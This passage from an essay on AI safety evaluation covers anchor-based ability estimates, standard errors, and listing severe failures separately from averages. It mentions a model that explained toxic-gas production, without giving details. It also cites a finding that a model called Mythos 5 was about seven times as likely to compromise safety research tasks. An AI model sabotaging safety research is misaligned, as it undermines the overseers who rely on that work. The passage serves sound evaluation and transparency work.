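Small developers don't have to calibrate anything if someone else has published anchors with known difficulties. They can run their model on the anchors and find the ability that best fits the results. With a discrimination of 1, 50 anchors close to the model's level give a standard error of about 0.28, which is enough to tell Heron from a model one unit below it most of the time. Publishing the results takes little extra work. The April proposal points out that developers generate the responses during the evaluation anyway, so they only need to convert, check and upload them.

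If the anchors are three units too easy for the model, the standard error rises to about 0.67, and the result is nearly useless for close comparisons. A developer working in Swahili or on medical advice may find no suitable anchors, and translating existing ones can change their difficulty. The most useful anchors are also secret, so a small developer can't download them. An institute would have to run the tests and decide who pays for them.

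### One failure that matters more than the rest

If Heron had refused to explain how to make the toxic gas, it would have failed 60 items instead of 61. Its ability would have risen by about 0.03, far less than the standard error, and its expected failure rates would hardly have changed. But for many readers, that one response matters more than the other 60 failures combined.

The report should list severe failures individually, above the abilities and averages, because even a statistically better ability estimate doesn't measure harm. For each failure, it should describe what the model provided, how many attempts it took, and whether the real product's safeguards would have stopped it, without repeating the dangerous details. The 15 easy items in the specimen serve a related purpose, since a failure on any of them would be important to know about.

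Few benchmarks distinguish severe failures from mild ones. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 they examined did so, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity thresholds.

Readers may miss a serious problem even when a developer reports it. Anthropic's June system card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, says the card disclosed this and other declines quietly, under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A fixed place at the top of the report would make such results harder to overlook, but the developer would still decide which failures count as severe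 unless an outside body set the rule.

A list of severe failures is also poor evidence of how often they happen. One failure in 200 items is consistent with a true rate on Harbour-like prompts anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. A tester who finds such a failure should therefore write many more items of the same kind and report the new count separately.
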